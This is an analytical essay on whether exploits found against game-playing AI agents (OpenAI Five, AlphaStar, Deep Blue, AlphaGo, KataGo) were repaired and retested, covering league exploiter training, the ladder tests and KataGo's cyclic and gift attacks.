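The most likely explanation is that a frozen copy played the public while the main run continued separately. The direct evidence for this is WIN.gg's report, which Berner and colleagues do not confirm. If so, none of the 42 defeats changed the version that lost. The main run learned from games against itself and ended within a day of the Arena's close, so it had no time to benefit either.

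OpenAI had the technical means to continue training the agent when it stopped. The developers had a method they called surgery, which let them change the game rules, the agent's inputs or the size of its network and then resume training with little loss of skill. They had done this more than twenty times, and had moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG. They could have added the winning teams' methods to training in the same way, though the agent might not have learned from them.

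### The analysis that followed

OpenAI had promised a more technical analysis once it had reviewed the Arena's outcomes. The December 2019 paper by Berner and colleagues has one paragraph on the Arena, which gives the totals and a note on abandoned games. The paper does not explain how any of the 29 teams won.

Its appendices don't answer the question either. They cover the training system, the network, the agent's view of the game and several experiments. The appendix on the agent's understanding examines its predictions during the first game against OG, which the agent won. Another, "Bloopers", describes mishaps in training.

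The appendices describe one weakness in the agent's play. It had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, a spell of the hero Earthshaker, and did worse with that hero in training games. The program that picked heroes used the agent's estimated chance of winning with each line-up, so it rated Earthshaker low. This kept the agent away from the hero but did not improve its use of the spell.

### Rerun

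OpenAI trained a successor, Rerun, to measure how much time and computation surgery had saved, not to repair anything. Rerun started from an untrained network and used the final versions of the game, the network design and the training program throughout. It needed 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of what OpenAI Five had used, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Berner and colleagues are inconsistent about how long Rerun's training took. In their main text, they date it from 18 May to 12 June 2019 but also say it took two months, while in an appendix they give 12 July as the end date. The July date is probably right, because their schedule includes a change of settings on day 42, which would have fallen at the end of June.

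Rerun's win rate of above 98% against OpenAI Five does not show whether the old holes were still open. Nothing suggests that OpenAI Five used the methods of the teams that had beaten it, so Rerun could have won nearly every game without ever facing those methods.

A hypothetical team that used some trick to beat OpenAI Five in nine games out of ten would have winning odds of 9 to 1. Rerun's odds against OpenAI Five were 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Ratings are based on the assumption that dividing the first odds by the second gives the team's odds against Rerun, which would be 9 to 49, or a 16% chance of winning. But the team might still win nine games in ten if Rerun shared the weakness that the trick exploited, or almost none if it didn't. All three outcomes are compatible with Rerun's record against OpenAI Five.

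Rerun may have shared OpenAI Five's weaknesses, since both agents learned by self-play with the same network design, and Berner and colleagues report no change to Rerun's training that drew on the Arena. They also had successive versions of Rerun estimate the chances of winning throughout the first OG game. As training progressed, these estimates converged on OpenAI Five's, although the two agents had learned from separate sets of games. This comparison covers only one game, and the agents may have agreed less in the odd situations that exploits depend on.

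Rerun may also have had a gap in its training. When the developers trained with every item available from the start, an expensive sword called the Divine Rapier sometimes made the agents' play steadily worse. A hero who dies drops the sword, and either side can pick it up, which probably made rewards too erratic to learn from. When the developers banned agents from buying it, the agents continued to improve. Berner and colleagues do not make clear whether the version that beat OpenAI Five had trained under this ban. If it had, it would have been as unprepared for a Divine Rapier as the 2017 agent was for Pajkatt's early wand.

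A rematch with the team that had won ten times would have been the simplest way to answer some of this through games against people. The list of major human matches ends with OG on 13 April 2019, five weeks before Rerun's training began, and Berner and colleagues report no human games against Rerun. The methods that won in the Arena therefore count as never changed for OpenAI Five and never tested against Rerun.

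## StarCraft II: did later versions of AlphaStar close the holes shown in January 2019?

After AlphaStar lost a public game in January 2019, DeepMind trained a new version and had it play several hundred games against people. There seems to be no public record of anyone trying the tactic that beat the earlier version on the new one, so nobody outside DeepMind knows whether the weakness remained.

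### The game that MaNa won

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat its first professional opponents, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in private matches. All ten games used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three races. On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced these results and broadcast a live match in which MaNa beat a new agent.

Most accounts of that game focus on MaNa's use of a warp prism, a flying Protoss transport, to drop two immortals into AlphaStar's main base. Immortals are heavily armoured walking machines that do well against stalkers, the lighter units that made up most of AlphaStar's army. When the stalkers came home to defend, MaNa flew the immortals out, and later he came back. This kept AlphaStar's army busy while he built up his own.

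*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report and discussion on the StarCraft site TL.net, credits the win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of immortals. Players in the discussion gave more credit to the warp prism, a transport unit. One thought AlphaStar had been comfortably ahead until the drops began, and should have split its stalkers to trap the prism.

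A single win does not show that a method is reliable, so MaNa had found only a promising candidate for an exploit. He had no chance to confirm it because DeepMind used a different agent in each of the eleven games.

### How the beaten agent differed from the earlier ones

The agents that won in December could see the whole map at once, except the areas the game hides from every player. The agent that lost had to move a camera, as people do, and could see details only of what was on its screen. DeepMind had also trained it for seven days, while the league that produced MaNa's earlier opponents had run for 14.

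DeepMind nevertheless considered it almost as strong as an agent with the full view. Both passed 7,000 on the company's internal estimate of MMR, StarCraft II's Elo-like matchmaking rating. That estimate came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so if none of them harassed opponents with transports, it could not reflect a weakness against that tactic.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considered three explanations for the loss and gave most weight to the camera and the short training. The agent coped badly with events on opposite sides of the map and was reluctant to split its army, possibly because it could not watch both places at once. As for training, the agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the agent that lost, and they lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

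His remaining explanation was that every version had flaws of this kind and that MaNa had learned to use one by his sixth game. Korzekwa thought this less likely but could not rule it out, because he could not know whether any agent had met MaNa's tactic in training. Trying the same drops on one of the December agents would have helped settle this, but DeepMind has not reported doing so.

### A league that searched for its own weaknesses

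The AlphaStar that DeepMind presented in October 2019 used a camera, had a stricter limit on its rate of actions and could play all three races. It was a new agent, not a repaired copy of the one that lost to MaNa. According to DeepMind, its training started only from networks that had imitated human games and used no agents from past experiments. Similar training could still have produced the same weakness again.

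The networks first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then improved by playing for 44 days in what DeepMind called the league. The system periodically saved frozen copies of them, which stayed in the league as opponents and numbered almost 900 by the end.

Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. Vinyals and colleagues had them play 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against past players of all kinds, and 15% against old main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

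Another three were main exploiters, which trained only to beat the main agents. If a main exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it could practise on older versions of the main agents first. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy to the league. The exploiter then restarted from the network trained to imitate human players and began searching for weaknesses again.

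The remaining six were league exploiters, which trained against past players from the whole league and looked for strategies that none of them could beat. After the system saved a copy of a league exploiter, there was a 25% chance that the exploiter would also start again from human imitation.

Finding a hole is of little use if the main agents rarely play the exploiter that found it. For this reason the system chose past opponents according to how much trouble they caused. If x(B) is a learning agent's estimated chance of beating opponent B, the probability of choosing B was

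P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The sum runs over all available opponents C, and the positive number p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. An opponent that the agent always beats has x = 1 and a weight of zero, so it is never chosen.

Suppose that p is 2 and the league holds 900 past players. The main agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time but wins only 20% of its games against the other one, an exploiter. With a uniform choice it would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900. Under the formula, each ordinary player has a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. The exploiter's share of the games is then

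0.64 / (899 × 0.0025 + 0.64) ≈ 22%

As the main agent learns to defend itself against an exploiter, its win rate x rises and the exploiter's share of its games falls. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the system could instead use f(x) = x(1 − x), which gives the most weight to opponents that the agent beats about half the time, so that it does not waste games on players far above its level.

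### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, on one map with Protoss on both sides, to measure how much the exploiters contributed. They trained one league with only main agents, then added each kind of exploiter in turn.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
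| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column shows how hard a whole league is to exploit, measured by its expected result against another population of agents when each side plays the best mixture of its members. Each kind of exploiter improved this figure by a little under 30 percentage points, so both seem to have helped.

The Elo ratings came from games against a fixed set of test agents, including 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full training run. The experiment therefore shows that leagues with exploiters produced agents that did better against the kind of opponents such leagues produce, but not how those agents would do against a person who had studied them.

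The rest of the test set is more informative on this point. It consisted of agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early rush with gun turrets or an early switch to flying units. No exploiters were used to train these agents. The full version of AlphaStar improved against them as it trained. The researchers do not mention whether any of the 17 strategies relied on transports.

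In the full league, the main exploiters also did worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues reasonably interpreted this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But each main exploiter started again from human imitation and had limited time, so the easy holes may have been closed while harder ones remained undiscovered.

### Holes found in training and holes found by people

The league routinely repaired weaknesses during training, much as researchers later did in Go by alternating attack and defence. But it could repair only the weaknesses that the exploiters found. After the magic wand defeat, OpenAI's developers added the human player's trick to the training. The equivalent for AlphaStar would have been a training opponent that copied MaNa's drops, but neither the paper nor DeepMind's announcements mention one.

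An exploiter may have found the tactic without help, since exploiters began by imitating people, who often use transport drops. If one did, the main agents would have had plenty of practice against it. But the paper does not list the weaknesses that the exploiters found, so an outsider can't tell whether this one was among them.

### The ladder test

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, announced that AlphaStar would play on the game's European ladder, the online system that matches players of similar skill. Most players opted in. They did not know which of their opponents, if any, was AlphaStar.

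DeepMind tested three stages of the agent. The first had only imitated people, the second had trained in the league for 27 days and the third for the full 44 days. This last version played 30 games with each race, with these results:

| Race played by AlphaStar | MMR | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
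| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

The often-quoted figure of 99.8% summarises these three results. AlphaStar was compared with about 90,000 active players on the European server, so roughly 60 of them were rated higher than its Protoss and roughly 220 higher than its Zerg.

The matches on anonymous accounts were a good test of AlphaStar's average strength but a weak test for exploits, because opponents had little chance to try the same idea on it repeatedly. The accounts lost their anonymity after 50 games in the second stage, and DeepMind halted that stage while the agent's rating was still rising. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly, which protected the measurement of its strength but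 made the agent even harder for opponents to study.

The number of games was also small. MaNa's win came with Protoss on both sides, and the final version played that match-up only 14 times on the ladder, winning 11. Suppose that one Protoss player in 20 would have tried repeated drops. The chance that none of 14 opponents did so is

0.95^14 ≈ 49%

Even a perfect score in those games would have been little evidence about whether this weakness remained. DeepMind published recordings of all the ladder games, so anyone can check whether the three winners used transports, but no one seems to have published an analysis of this.

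The choice of maps made things a little easier for AlphaStar. Blizzard had changed the set of seven ladder maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind did not retrain the agent for the new ones, so it played only on the four that remained from the old set. David Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Smithsonian magazine (*A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*) that AlphaStar had to train on any new map, while people adapt much more quickly.

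### What players noticed

Players who suspected they had met AlphaStar began to share recordings. One was Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the league for the top 2% of players. He beat an opponent that never used control groups, the shortcuts skilled players use to select units. Korzekwa looked at several such games in September. The accounts most likely to be AlphaStar won 90 to 95% of their matches at first, but they also made mistakes that good players almost never make, such as walling themselves into their base, crowding their army into a dangerous bottleneck, or sticking with a plan that was clearly failing.

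Korzekwa thought these mistakes resembled the one that MaNa had used. He took them as a sign that the agents tended not to learn defences against this kind of exploit, though he could not say whether longer training would have helped. Outsiders also could not know which version of AlphaStar had played in a given recording. The worst mistakes may have come from the version that had only imitated people, or from a person with odd habits.

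A remark by TLO is closer to the original weakness. He lost to the December agents, then advised DeepMind on the restrictions for the later version and co-authored the 2019 paper. In his statement in that paper, he says that now that AlphaStar had a limited camera, "it doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when he did several things at once. He meant this as evidence that the contest was fair. But Korzekwa also saw AlphaStar have trouble with events in two places in the January game, so part of the problem may have remained. TLO does not mention drops or claim that he could win this way.

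Other assessments from that autumn were more general. Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) described a rough consensus that the agent had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won anyway because it controlled its units so well. This would explain how AlphaStar could earn a high rating while making obvious mistakes.

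### Open play at BlizzCon

People could knowingly play against AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* reports that Blizzard set up computers for this at BlizzCon, its annual convention in California.

Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, played five games there. By spectators' accounts he lost four, two of them narrowly, playing without a warm-up or his own equipment. He won the only game in which AlphaStar played Terran, where it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after he had moved on to stronger ones. Serral plays Zerg, a race that has no warp prisms, so he could not have repeated MaNa's trick exactly.

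Some viewers noticed that AlphaStar still left gaps between its buildings, as it had in the summer's ladder games, and that Zerg units could run through them and kill its workers. These viewers believed they were watching a newer and more polished version. If they were right, this is the closest thing to a repeat test of a known AlphaStar weakness, and the weakness was still there. But nobody had planned it as a test, and DeepMind does not seem to have said publicly which version played.

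A streamer at the same event reportedly won seven of his ten games. A player with an even chance in each game would do at least that well about 17% of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence of an exploit. One viewer thought the streamer had mostly learned how to beat the agent by the end and would have won more than 90 of another hundred games. That is a guess, but playing several games in a row against a known opponent is a much better way to find an exploit than playing on the ladder was. Nobody seems to have organised a longer series.

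### How the project ended

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind did not announce a retirement date for its agent. On 30 October 2019, the day the paper appeared, Scientific American reported that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete. David Silver, who co-led the project, told the BBC that DeepMind might stop there rather than try to reach the level of the very best players. AlphaStar seems to have played no public games after BlizzCon. DeepMind had released recordings of AlphaStar's games and an outline of the training program, but not the trained networks.

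In January DeepMind hoped to evaluate a fully trained agent that used the camera. It later did so on the ladder, in anonymous games rather than a rematch. MaNa commented on the new version in DeepMind's October announcement, which does not mention any new games between him and AlphaStar.

Difficulty of repair is harder to rule out as a reason for stopping work on AlphaStar than it is for OpenAI Five. OpenAI announced its agent's retirement before the public found ways to beat it, whereas DeepMind stopped when it already knew of weaknesses and had not reached the level of the best players. DeepMind may have learned what it wanted from the game, or it may have judged that further progress would cost too much.

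No public source names an AlphaStar exploit that DeepMind fixed and then retested. MaNa's drops count as changed but never retested, because DeepMind replaced the agent for broader reasons and nobody reported trying the drops on its successor. The gaps between buildings count as never changed.

Researchers continued to work on StarCraft II. The *'AlphaStar' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists two projects from 2020 that trained their own agents, TStarBot-X and SCC, as well as *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which is about learning from a fixed collection of recorded games. TStarBot-X is a study of how to make league training more efficient. Measuring how exploitable such agents are could show whether league training generally leaves holes like the one MaNa found. It could not show whether the AlphaStar of October 2019 would have sent its whole army home to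 chase a warp prism, because that was a different network.

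## What can still be tested after an agent is retired

To test an old exploit on a retired agent, an outsider needs the agent's trained network, the program that connects it to the game, the version of the game it learned to play, and enough computing power to run the agent. The most important of these is the network, which consists of millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the agent responds to each situation. OpenAI and DeepMind described their agents at length and released recordings of their games, but neither company published the weights.

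### What OpenAI and DeepMind released

Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's network and training settings in detail and offer game recordings for download. An outsider who somehow obtained the weights would still have to rebuild the link to Dota 2. The developers used a debugger to load a helper program into the game, and their final method of reading the game state relied on a feature they had added with Valve's help. The agent also relied on hand-written scripts, so the network alone would not play as OpenAI Five did.

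Running the agent would be the easy part. Its 158.5 million weights would fill about 634 megabytes at four bytes each. Five copies of the network, one per hero, choose an action 7.5 times a second. At roughly two operations per weight, that comes to

2 × 158.5 million × 5 × 7.5 ≈ 12 billion operations per second

The true figure is higher because parts of the network run several times for each decision, but one modern graphics processor can perform trillions of operations per second. DeepMind reported that the January 2019 version of AlphaStar ran on a single desktop graphics processor.

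DeepMind released more than OpenAI, though much of it was not part of the agent. With Blizzard, DeepMind (2017) released an interface to StarCraft II, tools for building agents and a collection of human games, well before AlphaStar's first public match. A code package followed in August 2022. DeepMind says it contains network designs and programs for learning from recorded games, but no code for training an agent through play. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the package at 281 kilobytes. The part of AlphaStar's network that chooses actions has 55 million weights, which take up about 220 megabytes, so the package can't contain those weights.

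| Needed for a repeat test | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Not released | Not released |
| Link to the game | Described, not released | Released |
| Code for training through play | Described, not released | Outline only |
| Game version | 7.21d, from April 2019 | 4.6.2 for the January 2019 agents |
| Computing power to run it | Probably one graphics processor | One graphics processor for the January 2019 agents |

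The recordings are useful for working out how somebody won, but they cannot show what the agent would have done if its opponent had played differently. A player also cannot simply repeat the recorded actions against a changed agent, because the new game will diverge from the recorded one as soon as the agent responds differently.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes new agents rather than a release of AlphaStar. The researchers trained them on about 1.4 million selected human games, without letting them practise. The best one won 90% of its games against the older AlphaStar network trained only to imitate people, which suggests that DeepMind could still run at least one network from the original project. But we can learn little from the new agents about the game that MaNa won, because their training data came from game versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 and its ten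 maps do not include Catalyst, the map on which DeepMind trained its January 2019 agents.

### Why a copy cannot settle the question

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method with far less computing power in *TStarBot-X*. They set up a small league with one main agent and four exploiters, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at 1/30. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of unit. An opponent who prepared for those attacks might have beaten the main agent easily, but that weakness would have come from the small league, and AlphaStar would not necessarily have shared it.

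The researchers then added new training methods, and after 57 days their agent won 35 of 36 games against four strong human players. They released its weights, so anyone can look for exploits in it. It plays only one race, Zerg, on one map, and it does not use a camera. The camera is a leading possible cause of AlphaStar's loss to MaNa, so this agent could lack the weakness just because it has no camera, while the original did. Han and colleagues also note that access to the official ladder requires Blizzard's permission, so outsiders can't repeat DeepMind's ladder test with this agent.

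Even with the original code and computing power, a new training run would produce different weights. Four small Dota 2 runs with identical settings varied by only about two points on OpenAI's rating scale, where 8.3 points correspond to an 80% win rate. General strength is therefore fairly reproducible, but nobody has measured whether particular blind spots are too. If ten independently retrained agents were all vulnerable to the same exploit, the original probably would be too, but if only five were, we couldn't predict how the original would respond.

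### When the game changes

Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five played its matches on Dota 2 versions 7.13 to 7.21d. Version 7.20 changed the map and gave heroes an extra item slot. It also altered the hero Lich's abilities so much that OpenAI dropped him from the agent's selection. Even in that period, older agents were at a disadvantage when they played newer ones on an updated version.

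A surviving copy of OpenAI Five would have the same disadvantage in today's Dota 2, but to a greater degree. It might lose to an old trick because it did not understand the new items, or the trick might fail because Valve had changed a rule that made it work. Either result would be weak evidence about the 2019 agent. More training could adapt the network to the current game, but that would make it a different agent. A clean repeat of the test needs the old version of the game, but Valve normally moves all players to the latest one.

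StarCraft II is a little easier in this respect. Blizzard warned in *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* that updates might change the recording format, which can make old games harder to read. But Mathieu and colleagues still used recordings from 2019 versions several years later, and they judged the rule changes within their data small enough to ignore.

### Deep Blue: one rematch, then none

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Kasparov before and after a major repair. In their 1996 match, Kasparov lost the first game, then won three and drew two. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that after the first loss he studied the machine's play and used the weaknesses he found.

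IBM's developers spent most of the next year on the evaluation function, which scores positions. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a new chip that could recognise more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. Some of the added features addressed specific problems from the Kasparov games and practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The developers also more than doubled the number of chips.

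In the 1997 rematch, Kasparov followed the usual advice for beating computers, which was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. He said this worked perfectly in the first game and never again. In the second game he accepted a closed position, which Deep Blue was reputed to play badly, and lost. One rule in Deep Blue's evaluation function proved critical in that game. It gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file (a column of the board) blocked by a pawn that might soon open it by capturing.

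Kasparov's 1997 rematch with Deep Blue is better evidence of a successful repair than anything from Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because he had played the earlier version and knew what had worked against it. But the match was only six games, and the machine had also become faster. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, though Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and missed his chances.

Changes between games of the match were more limited. The developers chose a set of openings before each game, based partly on earlier results, and entered last-minute corrections in a small "override" book. They could adjust how much each feature counted, but adding a feature to the evaluation hardware required a new chip. On an earlier machine they had patched missing features in software, which slowed the machine and disrupted its search. Kasparov asked for printouts of Deep Blue's calculations,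 which might have helped outsiders follow any changes. About two weeks after the match, he complained that he still did not have them all.

Kasparov also challenged IBM to a ten-game match that autumn. He wanted an independent organiser and advance access to records of ten of the machine's games. IBM refused. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997), a chess column in The Spectator, reports that the company had moved Deep Blue to work on financial and medical data. An IBM spokesperson told the press, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." The machine later went to the Smithsonian museum in Washington, according to IBM's history page *Deep Blue*.

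The idea of a rematch lasted until January 2000. By then Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main developers, had left IBM and hoped to build a successor around Deep Blue's chess chip. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reports an open letter in which Hsu wrote that Kasparov had effectively backed down. This is only Hsu's account, and the proposed successor would not have been the machine Kasparov played in 1997.

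### AlphaGo and the fourth game

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It lost the fourth game after responding badly to Lee's 78th move, an unexpected wedge in the centre of the board. For several moves afterwards, AlphaGo still rated its chances of winning as good.

David Silver, who led the research, later called such misjudgements "delusions". He described the remedy as better learning through self-play, which would expose and correct errors in general, rather than a patch for Lee's move. Later versions won 60 fast online games against strong players around the start of 2017 and beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in all three games of a match that May. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

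Some of those games may have contained similar fights, but nobody seems to have arranged a public game to recreate the position, and Lee did not get a rematch. Go has no hidden information and its rules did not change, so a DeepMind researcher could have set up the board after Lee's wedge and seen the new version's reply within minutes. Outsiders could not do this without the weights. They can give the position to KataGo, but its reply would not show how the new version of AlphaGo would have played. On the public record, the weakness counts as changed but never retested.

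### What a missing test can tell us

Bayes' rule shows how far a missing test should move an estimate. Let F mean that a developer's change fixed a weakness, U that it did not, and N that no test appeared. Then

odds of F after N = odds of F before N × P(N | F) / P(N | U)

Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that the weakness is fixed at 40%, or odds of 40 to 60. If developers leave 90% of their agents untested whether or not the repair worked, the lack of a test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the estimate stays at 40%.

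At the other extreme, developers know whether each repair worked and never publish a test that the agent would fail. If they publish tests for only 10% of the successful repairs, the fraction is 0.9 / 1. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.60, and the estimate from 40% to 37.5%. If they published tests for half of the successful repairs, the estimate would fall to 25%. So a missing test is strong evidence of failure only where developers usually publish tests of successful repairs. There is no sign that the developers of these retired agents did so.

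Real developers often don't know whether a repair worked, which further weakens the link between their decision and the truth. The calculation also applies only if the agent changed, and the Arena version of OpenAI Five probably did not.

### Why developers stop

The developers gave ordinary reasons for stopping. OpenAI had chosen Dota 2 because it seemed beyond existing learning methods, then found that those methods worked with enough computing power. Its stated next aims were learning from less experience and cooperation between people and AI, and neither required finding out how the Arena's winners had won. IBM gave much the same reason in its remark about Mount Everest, as did DeepMind, which considered its StarCraft II benchmark met.

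Cost is a good explanation for ending training. Berner and colleagues estimate that only about 30% of spending on the training run went on the processors that updated the network, and most of the rest went on generating games. Cost is a weaker explanation for not testing a finished agent, because testing needs little computing power, although somebody still has to maintain the software and organise the games.

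The evidence that staff moved on is weaker. By August 2001, two of the three developers who wrote the Deep Blue paper worked for other companies. IBM had retired the machine four years earlier, so their departures may have resulted from that decision rather than caused it.

The suspicion that developers avoid tests they might fail is most plausible for Deep Blue. IBM estimated that the 1997 match had brought it $500 million of free publicity, and its share price rose by more than $10. A defeat in a third match could have damaged that publicity, and Keene writes that he had predicted IBM's withdrawal. But the 1996 match reportedly brought IBM more than $250 million of favourable publicity even though Deep Blue lost. IBM therefore had commercial reasons both to play again and to stop, and neither shows what result its managers expected.

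OpenAI and DeepMind both accepted some risk of public failure, OpenAI in the Arena and DeepMind on the StarCraft II ladder. Releasing the weights would have been a much tougher test, because attackers could have practised for as long as they liked. Tencent's researchers did release their agent's weights, hoping that players would use the agent as a sparring partner. OpenAI and DeepMind may have had other reasons for withholding theirs, such as preventing people from using a strong agent to cheat in online games, but neither seems to have explained its decision publicly.

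## Go: do fixes hold against new versions of the same attack?

KataGo is the best-tested agent in this comparison. More than once, researchers published attacks on it, its developer changed the training, and the researchers attacked the retrained agent. Each fix worked against the attack that prompted it, but none stopped newly trained versions of the cyclic attack, although these won less often than the original.

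### The pass attack and a patch written by hand

The passing trick, the first attack by Wang and colleagues, depends on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree which stones are dead (certain to be captured) and remove them before counting. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, which skip this step, so every stone on the board counts as alive. An empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stone touches it.

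The adversary enclosed one corner and scattered a few easily captured stones across the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the empty points around those stones counted for neither player. Training this adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

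The researchers then patched their own copy of KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could not lose even by passing for the rest of the game. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong, but if none of those games was a draw, the scores correspond to the patched version being about 30 Elo points weaker.

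Next they ran the whole attack again, training a new adversary from scratch against the patched version. It learned to win, but never by the passing trick, so the patch held. This is probably because the patch's rule prevents the program from throwing away a game by passing, whatever the position. KataGo's developer relied on training to address the other weakness that the new adversary found.

### How the cyclic attack works

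A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. A player captures a group by filling all of its liberties. In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties one at a time.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it, as an amateur would without much thought, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. In most of these games it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

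The adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues report that it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest 2022 network, which was searching 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The adversary's win rate fell only slowly with more search, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, often too early for the search to detect the danger.

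### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu's theory that the network repeatedly counts the same parts of a large ring is based on the fact that these networks were convolutional. In each layer, every point on the board receives information only from the points next to it, so information from the far end of a group takes many layers to arrive. Wu thinks the network passes running totals of liberties from stone to stone. If a stone received a total of three from its eastern neighbour and touched one more liberty itself, it would pass a total of four to the west.

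If the network goes around a ring of stones three times, it might count six liberties as 18 and treat a group that is about to die as safe. To count correctly, it would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Small loops cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can take in the whole shape.

There is some direct evidence for this account. When Wu edited problem positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the network stopped misjudging them. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions, one with a ring and one without, that differed by a single stone. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on rings changed those same parts. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

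He also tried such positions on three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged the rings badly. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Those rates are low, but this adversary loses to amateurs and should not win any games against programs that strong.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each.

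### KataGo's repair and the first retest

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Tseng and colleagues describe these positions as hand-written and based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of cyclic positions, and as the developer added these, the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

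From such a starting position, one copy of KataGo has a ring in danger and the other has a chance to capture it, so ordinary self-play can correct the network's estimates. After about two months, Wu saw a dramatic change in how the network judged many of these positions, and no sign that it had finished learning. Some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he called the effort a very early experiment.

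By May 2023, the fix worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits and only about 6% of games when KataGo did not search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the main visible change was that the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

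### The gift attack

KataGo's network from December 2023 had received 3.3 times as much training on cyclic positions as the May version. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December network in two ways. One run started from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and found a new attack.

In this "gift attack", the adversary has a dead group inside KataGo's territory. For no good reason, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones beside that group. KataGo can't then take one stone back, because that would repeat an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra turn to make its dead group safe. A lack of information about the rule can't fully explain KataGo's mistake, because it trained under superko and its network receives a marker for every move the rule bans, and because the gift would gain it nothing even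 if the rule did not exist.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm at that point, and kept making similar offers. An offer at move 344 brought a large dead group back to life, and another at move 366 did the same on the other side of the board and decided the game.

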